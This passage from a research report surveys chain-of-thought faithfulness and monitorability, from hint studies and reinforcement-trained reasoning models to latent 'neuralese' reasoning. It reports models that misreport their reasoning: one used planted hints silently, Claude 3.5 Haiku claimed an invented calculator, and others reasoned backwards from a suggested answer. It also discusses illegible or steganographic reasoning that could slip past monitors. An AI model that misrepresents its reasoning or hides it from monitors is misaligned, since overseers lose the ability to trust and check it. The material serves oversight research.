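With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points in two models to 38 in GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most about 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the decoding. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode the complex hints silently, or may have been less inclined to use them.

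METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided some of that ambiguity in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making sure that models used the hints. It first found that all the models it tested could interpret three of Anthropic's hints almost perfectly without written steps. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a fake note from a code repository that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

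Anthropic's standard required the text to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR also applied a looser standard, which required only that the text include every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, and then adding 7 to reach 23. This text fails Anthropic's standard because the dream is invented, but it passes the looser one because all the arithmetic is there. In 21,272 runs where the model couldn't use the clue without writing, METR found only three that plausibly failed the looser standard.

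That result follows partly from the design, since a model that can't decode a clue without writing must put the intermediate results somewhere in its text. The experiment also showed that another language model could follow those results, which isn't guaranteed once training changes how models write. The researchers used an unnatural prompt because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. They acknowledge that this prompt may have made the models mention clues unusually often.

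The text was informative even when it was unfaithful. METR gave a second model the question and the response, but not the clue, and asked whether the response had relied on a clue. The second model detected about 99% of the responses that had, including those where the first model could have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. When there was no clue, the second model was right 96% of the time.

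### Text that computes an answer and still misleads

Some chains of thought don't fit neatly into either explaining or computing. Anthropic's circuit study also traced some chains that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote before answering. To find the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64 in its activations, as its text described. It couldn't directly compute the cosine of 23,423, so it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.

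In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt said that a person had already calculated a final answer of 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the chain of thought changed to reach that answer.

This chain might well pass Lanham's tests of faithfulness. The 4 follows from the 0.8, and if someone changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably answer 3. From that line on, the model uses the text to compute the answer, but the line itself came from the hint.

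Other hints may have a subtler effect. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can tilt a model's choices as it reasons, while the text stays plausible and free of obvious gaps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) gives supporting evidence that hints can affect an answer through the written steps even when the steps never mention them. It also found that models mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, when allowed more computation.

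The essay on nudged reasoning concludes that such cases only slightly reduce the value of reading the text, because a nudge can cause some harmful behaviour but can't support complex scheming. That is less reassuring for a decision like choosing between two job applicants, where a bias needs no long calculation and so may not appear in the text.

How much a model needs its text also depends on the model. In Dhoot's experiments, most models needed written steps to decode hints that involved multiplying three- to five-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. The task was easier than full multiplication because the models needed only the remainder after division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. When models followed hints they could have decoded silently, they still wrote about the hints at least 70% of the time. Dhoot suspects that training encouraged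 this habit and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

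## 2024–2025: Training by reward, and text that became hard to read

In 2021 Nye and colleagues suggested that a model could learn to use a scratchpad through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. About three years later, this kind of training produced the first reasoning models. It also changed how the steps read, because earlier models had imitated solutions that people wrote for other people, while a model trained by reward can learn to write any text that leads to a right answer.

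### Keeping the solutions that worked

An early version of the idea needed only ordinary training. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had thousands of questions with answers but only a handful of worked examples. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write a rationale and an answer for every question. They kept a rationale only if its answer was correct, so nobody had to check the reasoning itself. They then trained the original model on the rationales they kept and used the improved model to write the next batch.

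The loop stalls when the model can't answer any of the remaining questions correctly. For these, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale that led to it. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct in the prompt, the model only has to explain why that makes sense. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the answer by itself. This teaches a model to argue for a conclusion it already has and to leave out where the conclusion came from. Anthropic later found similar behaviour when it planted hints in questions.

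With this method, GPT-J scored 72.5% on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% when it trained on the answers alone. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. GPT-J also reached 89.5% after 16 rounds on sums of numbers with up to five digits, written in Nye and colleagues' format. A version that trained on 10,000 sums without steps scored 76.3%.

Filtering by the answer is a weak check on the reasoning, though. Each everyday-knowledge question has five options, so a worthless rationale has about a one-in-five chance of reaching the right answer and entering the training data.

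Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each attempt, the weights change in proportion to

reward × ∇ log *p*(rationale and answer | question),

where the second factor is the direction of change that makes this particular text more likely. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0, which has the same effect as throwing the rationale away. A right answer makes the whole rationale more likely, including any bad steps in it.

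### Paying people to read every step

Ought argued in 2022 for supervising how a system reaches its results, not just the results. OpenAI tried this on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People read a model's solutions and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate at that point, with any calculation easy to verify. A positive step met the same requirements and also made progress towards the solution. A step that failed any of the requirements for neutral was negative.

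These rules rewarded legibility as well as correctness. Labelers marked a step as negative if it jumped to a correct result through a calculation they couldn't easily check. They could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their misunderstandings, but they had no reference solution.

In the first version of the task, labelers built a solution one step at a time by choosing among the model's suggestions. This was slow, and they often got stuck in a long series of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but led nowhere. In the second version, the model wrote the whole solution in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step.

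Having people grade each step is expensive, especially when solutions are long and hard. A developer can train a second model to imitate the graders, but the model being graded may then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using such models to grade reasoning tasks. For mathematics and programming, developers had a cheaper option, because a short program can compare a number with the right answer or run code against tests.

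### Rewarding the answer alone

OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that this was the moment the company became confident it could train models at scale to form their own chains of thought. He spent that night in the office with a colleague, thinking about what would follow.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed. On AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 45% for the preview and 74% for the full o1. Accuracy rose with more training and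 when the model spent longer on each problem.

OpenAI gave few details of the training. Four months later DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a recipe that reached about the same level. Its purest version is a model called R1-Zero, which began as an ordinary pretrained model and learned to reason without studying any worked examples first. For each question, it wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a right answer and another for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. The software then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

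*A* = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all of them use the markers. The right ones get *A* = +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes every token in a right attempt more likely and every token in a wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to *A*.

The reward doesn't depend on how readable the text is. An attempt that sets out its steps in clear English earns the same reward as one that jumps between English and Chinese, if both end in the right number. The reward for using the markers doesn't depend on the text between them either.

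R1-Zero's habit of writing readably came from the human text in its original training. The only part of the reward training that kept the model near that starting point was a small penalty, weighted at 0.001, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But the researchers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so small changes could still add up. They deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

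During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. After writing one of these words, the model often goes back over an earlier step. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. But the text was often hard to read, and a single chain sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

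### What it cost to keep to one language

DeepSeek wanted a model that people would like to use, so it trained R1 in several more stages. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, R1 received an extra reward equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. For a question in English, a chain with 180 English words out of 200 would receive 0.9. The researchers also used the model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later stage of training. Because its text was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", they discarded chains that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

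The R1 researchers tested the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model from increasingly mixing languages as training went on. It left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores, which the researchers accepted because people prefer text they can read. The full R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly higher than R1-Zero. Making the text more readable therefore did not obviously hurt performance on that test, though R1's other training may have helped.

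DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance only slightly, partly because it was so easy to satisfy. Text made entirely of English words earns full marks, even if it is nonsense. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to study the raw reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and documented odd vocabulary in it, such as "disclaim illusion watchers". The phrase has no ordinary meaning, but DeepSeek's reward would have given it a perfect score because each word is English.

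### Fourteen models, and what weaker models can follow

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) looked for this kind of text in 14 reasoning models, using another AI model as the judge. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in the middle of their reasoning, then returned to coherent language for the final answer. R1's reasoning contained such text despite its language reward. Claude models were much more legible, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make reasoning illegible. But Anthropic hasn't published a training recipe as detailed as DeepSeek's, so it's hard to tell what kept Claude's reasoning legible.

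Among models that had the same kind of training, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Legibility also fell as questions got harder. This complicates the argument that hard tasks force models to put their reasoning into text. The text may well contain the intermediate results, but a reader is least likely to understand them on the hardest questions.

When Jose cut off the reasoning where it became too hard to read and made the models answer from the text before the cut, accuracy fell by 53%. Some of the useful reasoning therefore seems to happen in or after the unreadable parts. The experiment can't show that the strange words themselves contribute to the answer, because cutting a chain also shortens it. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models often change their answers when they lose the end of a readable chain.

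Text can also be fluent and still be hard to follow, because it leaves out steps that the reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this by giving two small models the beginning of a stronger model's chain of thought and asking them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the small models' accuracy. They did this for 12 open models on problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests. These are the results for six of them, with rank 1 as the most helpful or the shortest:

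| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for short chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model was nearly the least helpful to weaker ones. Across all 12 models, more accurate ones tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2 and R1 were both accurate and helpful. Length mattered more, and models that wrote long chains with plenty of repetition and backtracking generally helped the small models more. Because a long chain may help simply by stating the answer early, the researchers repeated the analysis using only beginnings that didn't yet contain the answer, and the ranking stayed much the same.

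R1 comes third here, although Jose found its text often illegible. Jose looked for meaningless passages, while Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a weak model could use the whole chain. A long chain can contain plenty of nonsense and still include every step a reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues also used only problems that all the large models had solved. Those are the easier ones, on which R1 is probably clearest.

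The same team then asked small models to judge whether a chain of thought had reached the right answer. They scored each judge from 0 to 1, combining the share of wrong chains it caught with the share of the chains it flagged that were actually wrong. On mathematics problems that most of the large models got wrong, the judges scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2's chains and 0.85 on R1's, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. They scored higher, at 0.63, on the chains of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and less accurate model from the same family. On the science questions, helpful chains were no easier to judge once the researchers controlled for length. A small model that doesn't know the relevant facts can't tell whether a step is true, however clear the writing is.

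Models receive none of this information during training. Roytburg and colleagues scored the same chains with three reward models, which developers use to grade text, and found almost no relation between the scores and how much a chain helped weaker models.

### Shorthand, leftovers or brevity

The strange text might be a shorthand that helps the model, like numbers for the orders of the five cups. A reward for right answers would encourage this if the shorthand made mistakes less likely. Jose's results fit this explanation, since the odd text appears more on hard questions and accuracy drops when the model can't continue past it. DeepSeek's small experiment is evidence against it. If mixing languages had been an important shorthand, banning it should have hurt the model's mathematics, and it didn't. Jose also considers steganography, where a text carries information that an ordinary reader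 can't see.

The odd words may instead do nothing. R1-Zero's training gave every token in a successful attempt the same credit. If a model happens to write "watchers" in several right answers to the same question, the word becomes more likely next time, even though it contributed nothing. Over many questions these accidents should mostly cancel out, but some will remain, and only a weak penalty pulls the text back towards ordinary English. Jose calls these leftovers vestigial tokens. They could be more common on harder questions simply because the chains are longer.

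A third explanation is pressure to be brief. If training penalizes length, a model can drop words and then whole steps, as it might have under the reward for short scratchpads that Nye and colleagues proposed. This doesn't fit R1-Zero, whose chains got longer as they got messier. It fits GPT-OSS-120B better, since that model writes fairly short chains with little repetition, and readers seem to struggle because of what it leaves out. Roytburg and colleagues attribute its condensed style to training for efficiency, though they don't test this.

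The causes may well differ from model to model. Researchers could separate them by rewriting only the odd passages in plain English and letting the model continue. If accuracy held up, the exact words would not have been necessary. Lanham and colleagues did something similar in 2023 and found almost no loss of accuracy, but their model already wrote in ordinary English.

### The legibility tax

Training by reward had made a model's text hard to read before o1 appeared. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became very accurate. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution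 was correct, became slower and made more mistakes as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers turned training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts its solution, which must be correct in the prover's "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the verifier trains again on examples of both. After a few rounds it has trained on many misleading solutions, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a suspicious reader can check.

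The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. An even smaller verifier, with a tenth of that compute, made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those the model had written before any of this training. The prover was also much more accurate than before, but less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It is far larger than the loss from DeepSeek's language reward, which is unsurprising, since writing in one language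 is much easier than writing so that a weaker reader can catch every mistake.

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a solver only to get right answers, and a translator then turns its solution into one that a small verifier can check. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A single model that had to do both jobs got 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the tax, because the single model had to write its checkable solution without any private working beforehand. The researchers say this may have been another main cause of its low score. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

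They call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, a much weaker condition than the one this report uses. The translation lets a reader check the answer, but it needn't resemble what the solver did. That may be enough for a mathematics problem. If someone wants to know why a model recommended one job applicant over another, a well-argued case for the same applicant doesn't help much, and the solver's own text is as hard to read as before.

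### Who gets to read the text

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read everything it writes. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users. It showed them a summary written by a model, and trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This required letting the model write its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. It also did not want to show users text that lacked this training. Developers generally avoid rewarding the content of a chain of thought because a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing how it reaches its answers. DeepSeek was a partial exception. When training R1, it graded only the final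 answer for helpfulness but graded both the reasoning and the answer for safety.

OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, who builds software with language models, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision, but the worry about competitors was reasonable. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, and they reasoned much better than the ordinary versions of the same models.

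The safety argument has a gap, because a company can show text to its users without training on their reactions. Two years later, Pachocki gave a fuller version, saying that OpenAI had hidden the text mainly to protect it from pressure to supervise it "in the long term", and secondarily to stop competitors from copying it. His argument makes more sense given Korbak and colleagues' point that customers who read the reasoning give a company a reason to make it look safe.

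Anthropic at first decided differently, and showed users the raw text when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) argues that people can understand and check an answer better if they see the reasoning, and that contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer had already helped researchers look for deception. It also says the text is interesting to read. Some of the company's mathematicians and physicists thought it resembled their own way of working through a hard problem.

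Anthropic also described the drawbacks in the same announcement. It hadn't trained the reasoning to have Claude's usual personality, so users might find it cold, and the reasoning could contain wrong or half-finished ideas. People trying to get around the model's safeguards could learn from reading it. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that others would read its thoughts might start to hide some of them. Anthropic encrypted the rare passages on dangerous subjects and called the feature a research preview.

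The preview didn't last. With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarise long chains of thought. Only about 5% of chains were long enough to need a summary, and users could read the rest in full. Customers who wanted the raw text of the long ones had to contact the sales team. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, users never saw the raw chain of thought. They got a summary or nothing, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that their software sent back so that Claude could continue the conversation.

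Most of the evidence about legibility comes from open models. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries. A summary can be easy to read even when the text it summarizes is not, and only the developer can compare the two.

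## 2024–2026: Moving reasoning from words into activations

Even a perfectly legible chain of thought passes very little information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits, while a vector of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. That is about 3,700 times as much, compared with roughly 1,000 times in the small Gemma model. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups built models that keep their intermediate steps in activations instead of words. They call this latent reasoning, and its fully unreadable form is informally called "neuralese".

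The ratio of 3,700 exaggerates the possible gain because many of the stored bits only record numbers more precisely than the next step needs. Some steps also need very little information. The order of five cups is one of 120 possibilities, or about 7 bits, which is less than one token can hold. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on what latent reasoning would mean for AI safety, warns that the theoretical ratio shouldn't hold in practice. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* mentions that tokens may already capture the differences between vectors that matter, so the model loses only detail it didn't need. But the essay argues that it would be surprising if symbols for human speech sounds were the best medium for a machine.

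Speed was the more practical motive. A model that writes out its steps when multiplying two five-digit numbers produces about 75 tokens, and each token needs its own forward pass.

### Training the written steps away

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to move reasoning from written text into a model's layers. They used a teacher model that wrote out its steps. The teacher's activations form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each written token. The researchers took one vector per layer along the diagonal, from the first layer near the start of the reasoning to the last layer near the end. They trained a student model to answer using the question and these vectors. They trained another network, the emulator, to predict the vectors from the question alone. Then they joined the emulator to the student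 and trained the pair on questions and answers.

Accuracy depended on the number of layers. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24, multiplied five-digit numbers with 96% accuracy this way, compared with 2% when trained only on questions and answers. GPT-2 Small, which has 12, reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, the researchers could at first translate the emulator's predictions back into words that looked much like the teacher's steps. At that stage, the joined system solved 9.4% of the problems. After the final round of training it solved 21.9%, but the translated words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%, so much of the gain came from letting the hidden steps diverge from the written ones.

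In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced a simpler method that needs only one model. The model first learns to write out all its steps. The researchers then delete those steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left. The table shows this for 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, with every number written backwards so that the ones digit comes first.

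| Stage of training | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Start | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| One token removed | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| Three tokens removed | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| All removed | 8 0 4 |

GPT-2 Small did far better with this method than with direct training:

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Steps trained away | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
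| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The model had learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without 246 tokens of working, and it answered about 11 times as fast. Although the model has only 12 layers, this is compatible with the argument that long calculations need written steps, because multiplication doesn't have to be a long calculation. A circuit can work out all 81 products of single digits at the same time and then add them up in parallel, and multiplication is in TC0, the class of problems that shallow, parallel circuits can solve. The model also gets a new forward pass for each of the 18 or so digits of the answer, and each pass can use the digits already written. The written steps used in training probably guided the model to a parallel method that it couldn't find from answers alone. The same training probably wouldn't work for long lists of cup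 swaps.

The method also had trouble with some problems that people find easier. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 51% of GSM8K without written steps, up from 38% with direct training but well below the 68% it solved with written steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 31%, compared with 28% with direct training and 74% with written steps. On multiplication of 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps, but removing part of them made it four times as fast while keeping accuracy above 70%.

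Training was slow and fragile. The researchers removed eight tokens in each pass through the data, and removing 16 made training fail. Two runs with an aggressive schedule differed only in their random seed, and only one learned the task.

### Feeding an activation back in

A model trained to stop writing out its steps still has to fit the calculation into its layers. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets it run through those layers more times before answering. An ordinary model turns its last layer's activation into a token, then turns that token into a new vector for the first layer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skipped both conversions and fed the activation straight back in as the next input. One marker in the text switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to words.

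The researchers, most of them at Meta, taught GPT-2 to do this in stages. For GSM8K they used two latent steps for each written step, so a solution with three written steps went through these stages:

1. The model writes all three steps and the answer.
2. It runs two latent steps, then writes the second and third steps and the answer.
3. It runs four latent steps, then writes the third step and the answer.
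4. It runs six latent steps, then writes the answer.

Training optimized the latent steps only to make the remaining text easier to predict, so a latent step doesn't have to encode the written step it replaced.

Besides GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might include the facts that Alex is a grimpus and every grimpus is a rorpus, along with many similar ones, and the model must choose which of two categories Alex belongs to. The harder set, ProsQA, contains more chains of facts that don't lead to the answer.

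| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Latent steps from the start, without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA but almost 9 points lower on GSM8K. It generated about a third as many tokens as written reasoning on GSM8K and a tenth as many on ProntoQA, counting each latent step as a token. In GPT-2 Small, a vector at 16 bits per number holds nearly 800 times as many bits as a token, so most of the extra capacity did not reduce the token count in this experiment.

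### Several paths at once

Hao and colleagues proposed an explanation for the result on ProsQA. A model that writes "Alex is a lempus" has to continue from that step, even if it doesn't lead to the answer. An activation could instead represent several possible next steps at once, with a different weight on each, and the model could drop the bad ones later. This would resemble breadth-first search, which looks at every option one step away before any that are two steps away.

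To test this, they made the model switch back to words early and read off the probability of each category. In one puzzle, "lempus" ranked first after one latent step, with a probability of 0.33. After two steps, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87. It can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so the first step had evidently not ruled out other paths. Across the test set, the probabilities were more spread out after the first latent step than after the second.

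One result in the table above poses a problem for this explanation. A model that went through the same training stages but had no latent steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA, almost as high as Coconut, even though it can't have been searching from one latent step to the next.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, followed this up by testing Coconut and a related method called CODI. CODI trains a model to reason both in words and in activations, and brings the activations at a key point in the latent version closer to those in the written one. When the researchers removed all six latent steps, the models almost always gave the same answers on both sets of logic puzzles.

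They then trained models that could answer immediately, in written steps or in latent steps, so all three ways of answering benefited from the same training data. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent steps gave no advantage over an immediate answer, and CODI's changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The gain Hao and colleagues reported therefore seems to come from how they trained the model. The model might still search while it reads the question, or when it has latent steps, but it doesn't need those steps to solve these puzzles.

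Theorists have shown that a chain of activations can solve certain problems about routes through a network more efficiently than a chain of tokens, because it can follow many routes at once. Nobody has yet shown that a trained model succeeds on ProsQA for this reason. Latent steps do help on GSM8K, but Coconut still did worse there than written steps.

### Running the same layers again

A model can also do more hidden work before each token, without passing anything extra to the next one. Designs with recurrent depth run the same layers several times, as the Universal Transformer did in 2018. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger model of this kind, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of text. Two of its eight layers read the input, four form a block that repeats, and two produce the output. When the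 block runs 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The block starts from random numbers and receives the input again on every loop. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32 so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. To save memory, the researchers adjusted the weights using only the last eight loops.

The first training run failed because repeated mixing made the activations at every position in the text almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. The third run succeeded after the researchers changed how the layers rescale their numbers and trained the model in smaller steps.

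More loops improved the answers. On an easy set of science questions, accuracy was 57% with 4 loops, 66% with 8, 68% with 16 and 70% with 32. On GSM8K, the model solved no problems with one loop and about 35% of them with 32, by the stricter scoring rule. The GSM8K prompt included worked examples, so the model could write steps as well as loop.

The researchers also trained a version that ran the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this version solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The looped model did far more arithmetic per token, so the comparison shows that looping helps a model with a fixed number of parameters, but it doesn't show whether looping is the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

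In October 2025, researchers at ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, which they trained on almost ten times as much text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers and the other with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run all their layers four times per token, giving them effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. The team began with eight loops but cut this to four because training was unstable.

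The next table gives the scores after different numbers of loops. For OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, the team used versions of Ouro trained on millions of written solutions.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
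| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop. The scores in the first row are low partly because the models were trained to use four loops, and stopping after one cuts the computation short. Beyond four or five loops the scores fall, in one case by almost half, so a user can't solve a harder problem just by adding loops.

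With four loops, the smaller Ouro scored 82% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 60% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters. On MMLU, Ouro scored 67% and Qwen3-4B scored 73%. The two were trained on different data, so loops can't fully explain these differences. But the pattern fits what Zhu and colleagues found in small controlled experiments. Looped and ordinary models could both memorise about 2 bits of fact per parameter. On nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations and no written steps, a model with 3 layers run four times scored 92%, while an ordinary model with 12 layers, which does the same amount of computation, scored 35%. Loops seem to improve a model's ability to combine facts, but not the number of facts it can store.

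Later work on these designs includes *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) and *RecurTrace* (2026). *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop is still another full pass through the block, so the time to produce a token grows with the number of loops. In the usual implementation, the memory for stored activations grows too.

### Loops per token and feedback between tokens

Coconut and Ouro both count as latent reasoning, but they hide very different amounts of computation. A 100-layer model that runs its layers four times per token can do about 400 sequential steps before it has to write a token. For a calculation of 100,000 sequential steps, it would still have to write intermediate results into the text about 250 times. A fixed number of loops multiplies the depth of a forward pass by a constant, so the theorems about fixed depth still apply.

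If the same model feeds its last activation back in 1,000 times, it can do all 100,000 steps without writing a word. The late results return to the first layer in a form that nobody can read, and the length of the hidden calculation is limited only by the number of latent steps the developer allows. Feedback between positions therefore removes the readable bottleneck, while loops only let the model do more steps each time before it has to pass through it.

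Small engineering choices can turn one design into the other. Geiping and colleagues normally started the loop for each new token from random numbers. They also tried starting it from the final state of the previous token, which their model could do without extra training. The model then needed only one or two fewer loops per token, but the change lets activations carry over from one token to the next.

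Zhu and colleagues arrived at something similar while trying to save memory. Ouro normally stores separate activations for each of its four loops. For text the model had written itself, they found that keeping only the last loop's activations hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K (78.85% instead of 78.92%). The first loop at a new position can then read results from the last loop at earlier positions. MBaert warned that this kind of sharing could undermine the argument that long calculations have to appear in the text. Zhu and colleagues measured its effect on accuracy and memory but did not test whether the model used it to carry a calculation forward.

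### Sixty-four tokens that are not words

A model can also write its reasoning in tokens that aren't ordinary language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 initially meaningless tokens, with names like TOKEN_A and TOKEN_B, to a model's vocabulary. The model writes up to 128 of these tokens before responding in ordinary text.

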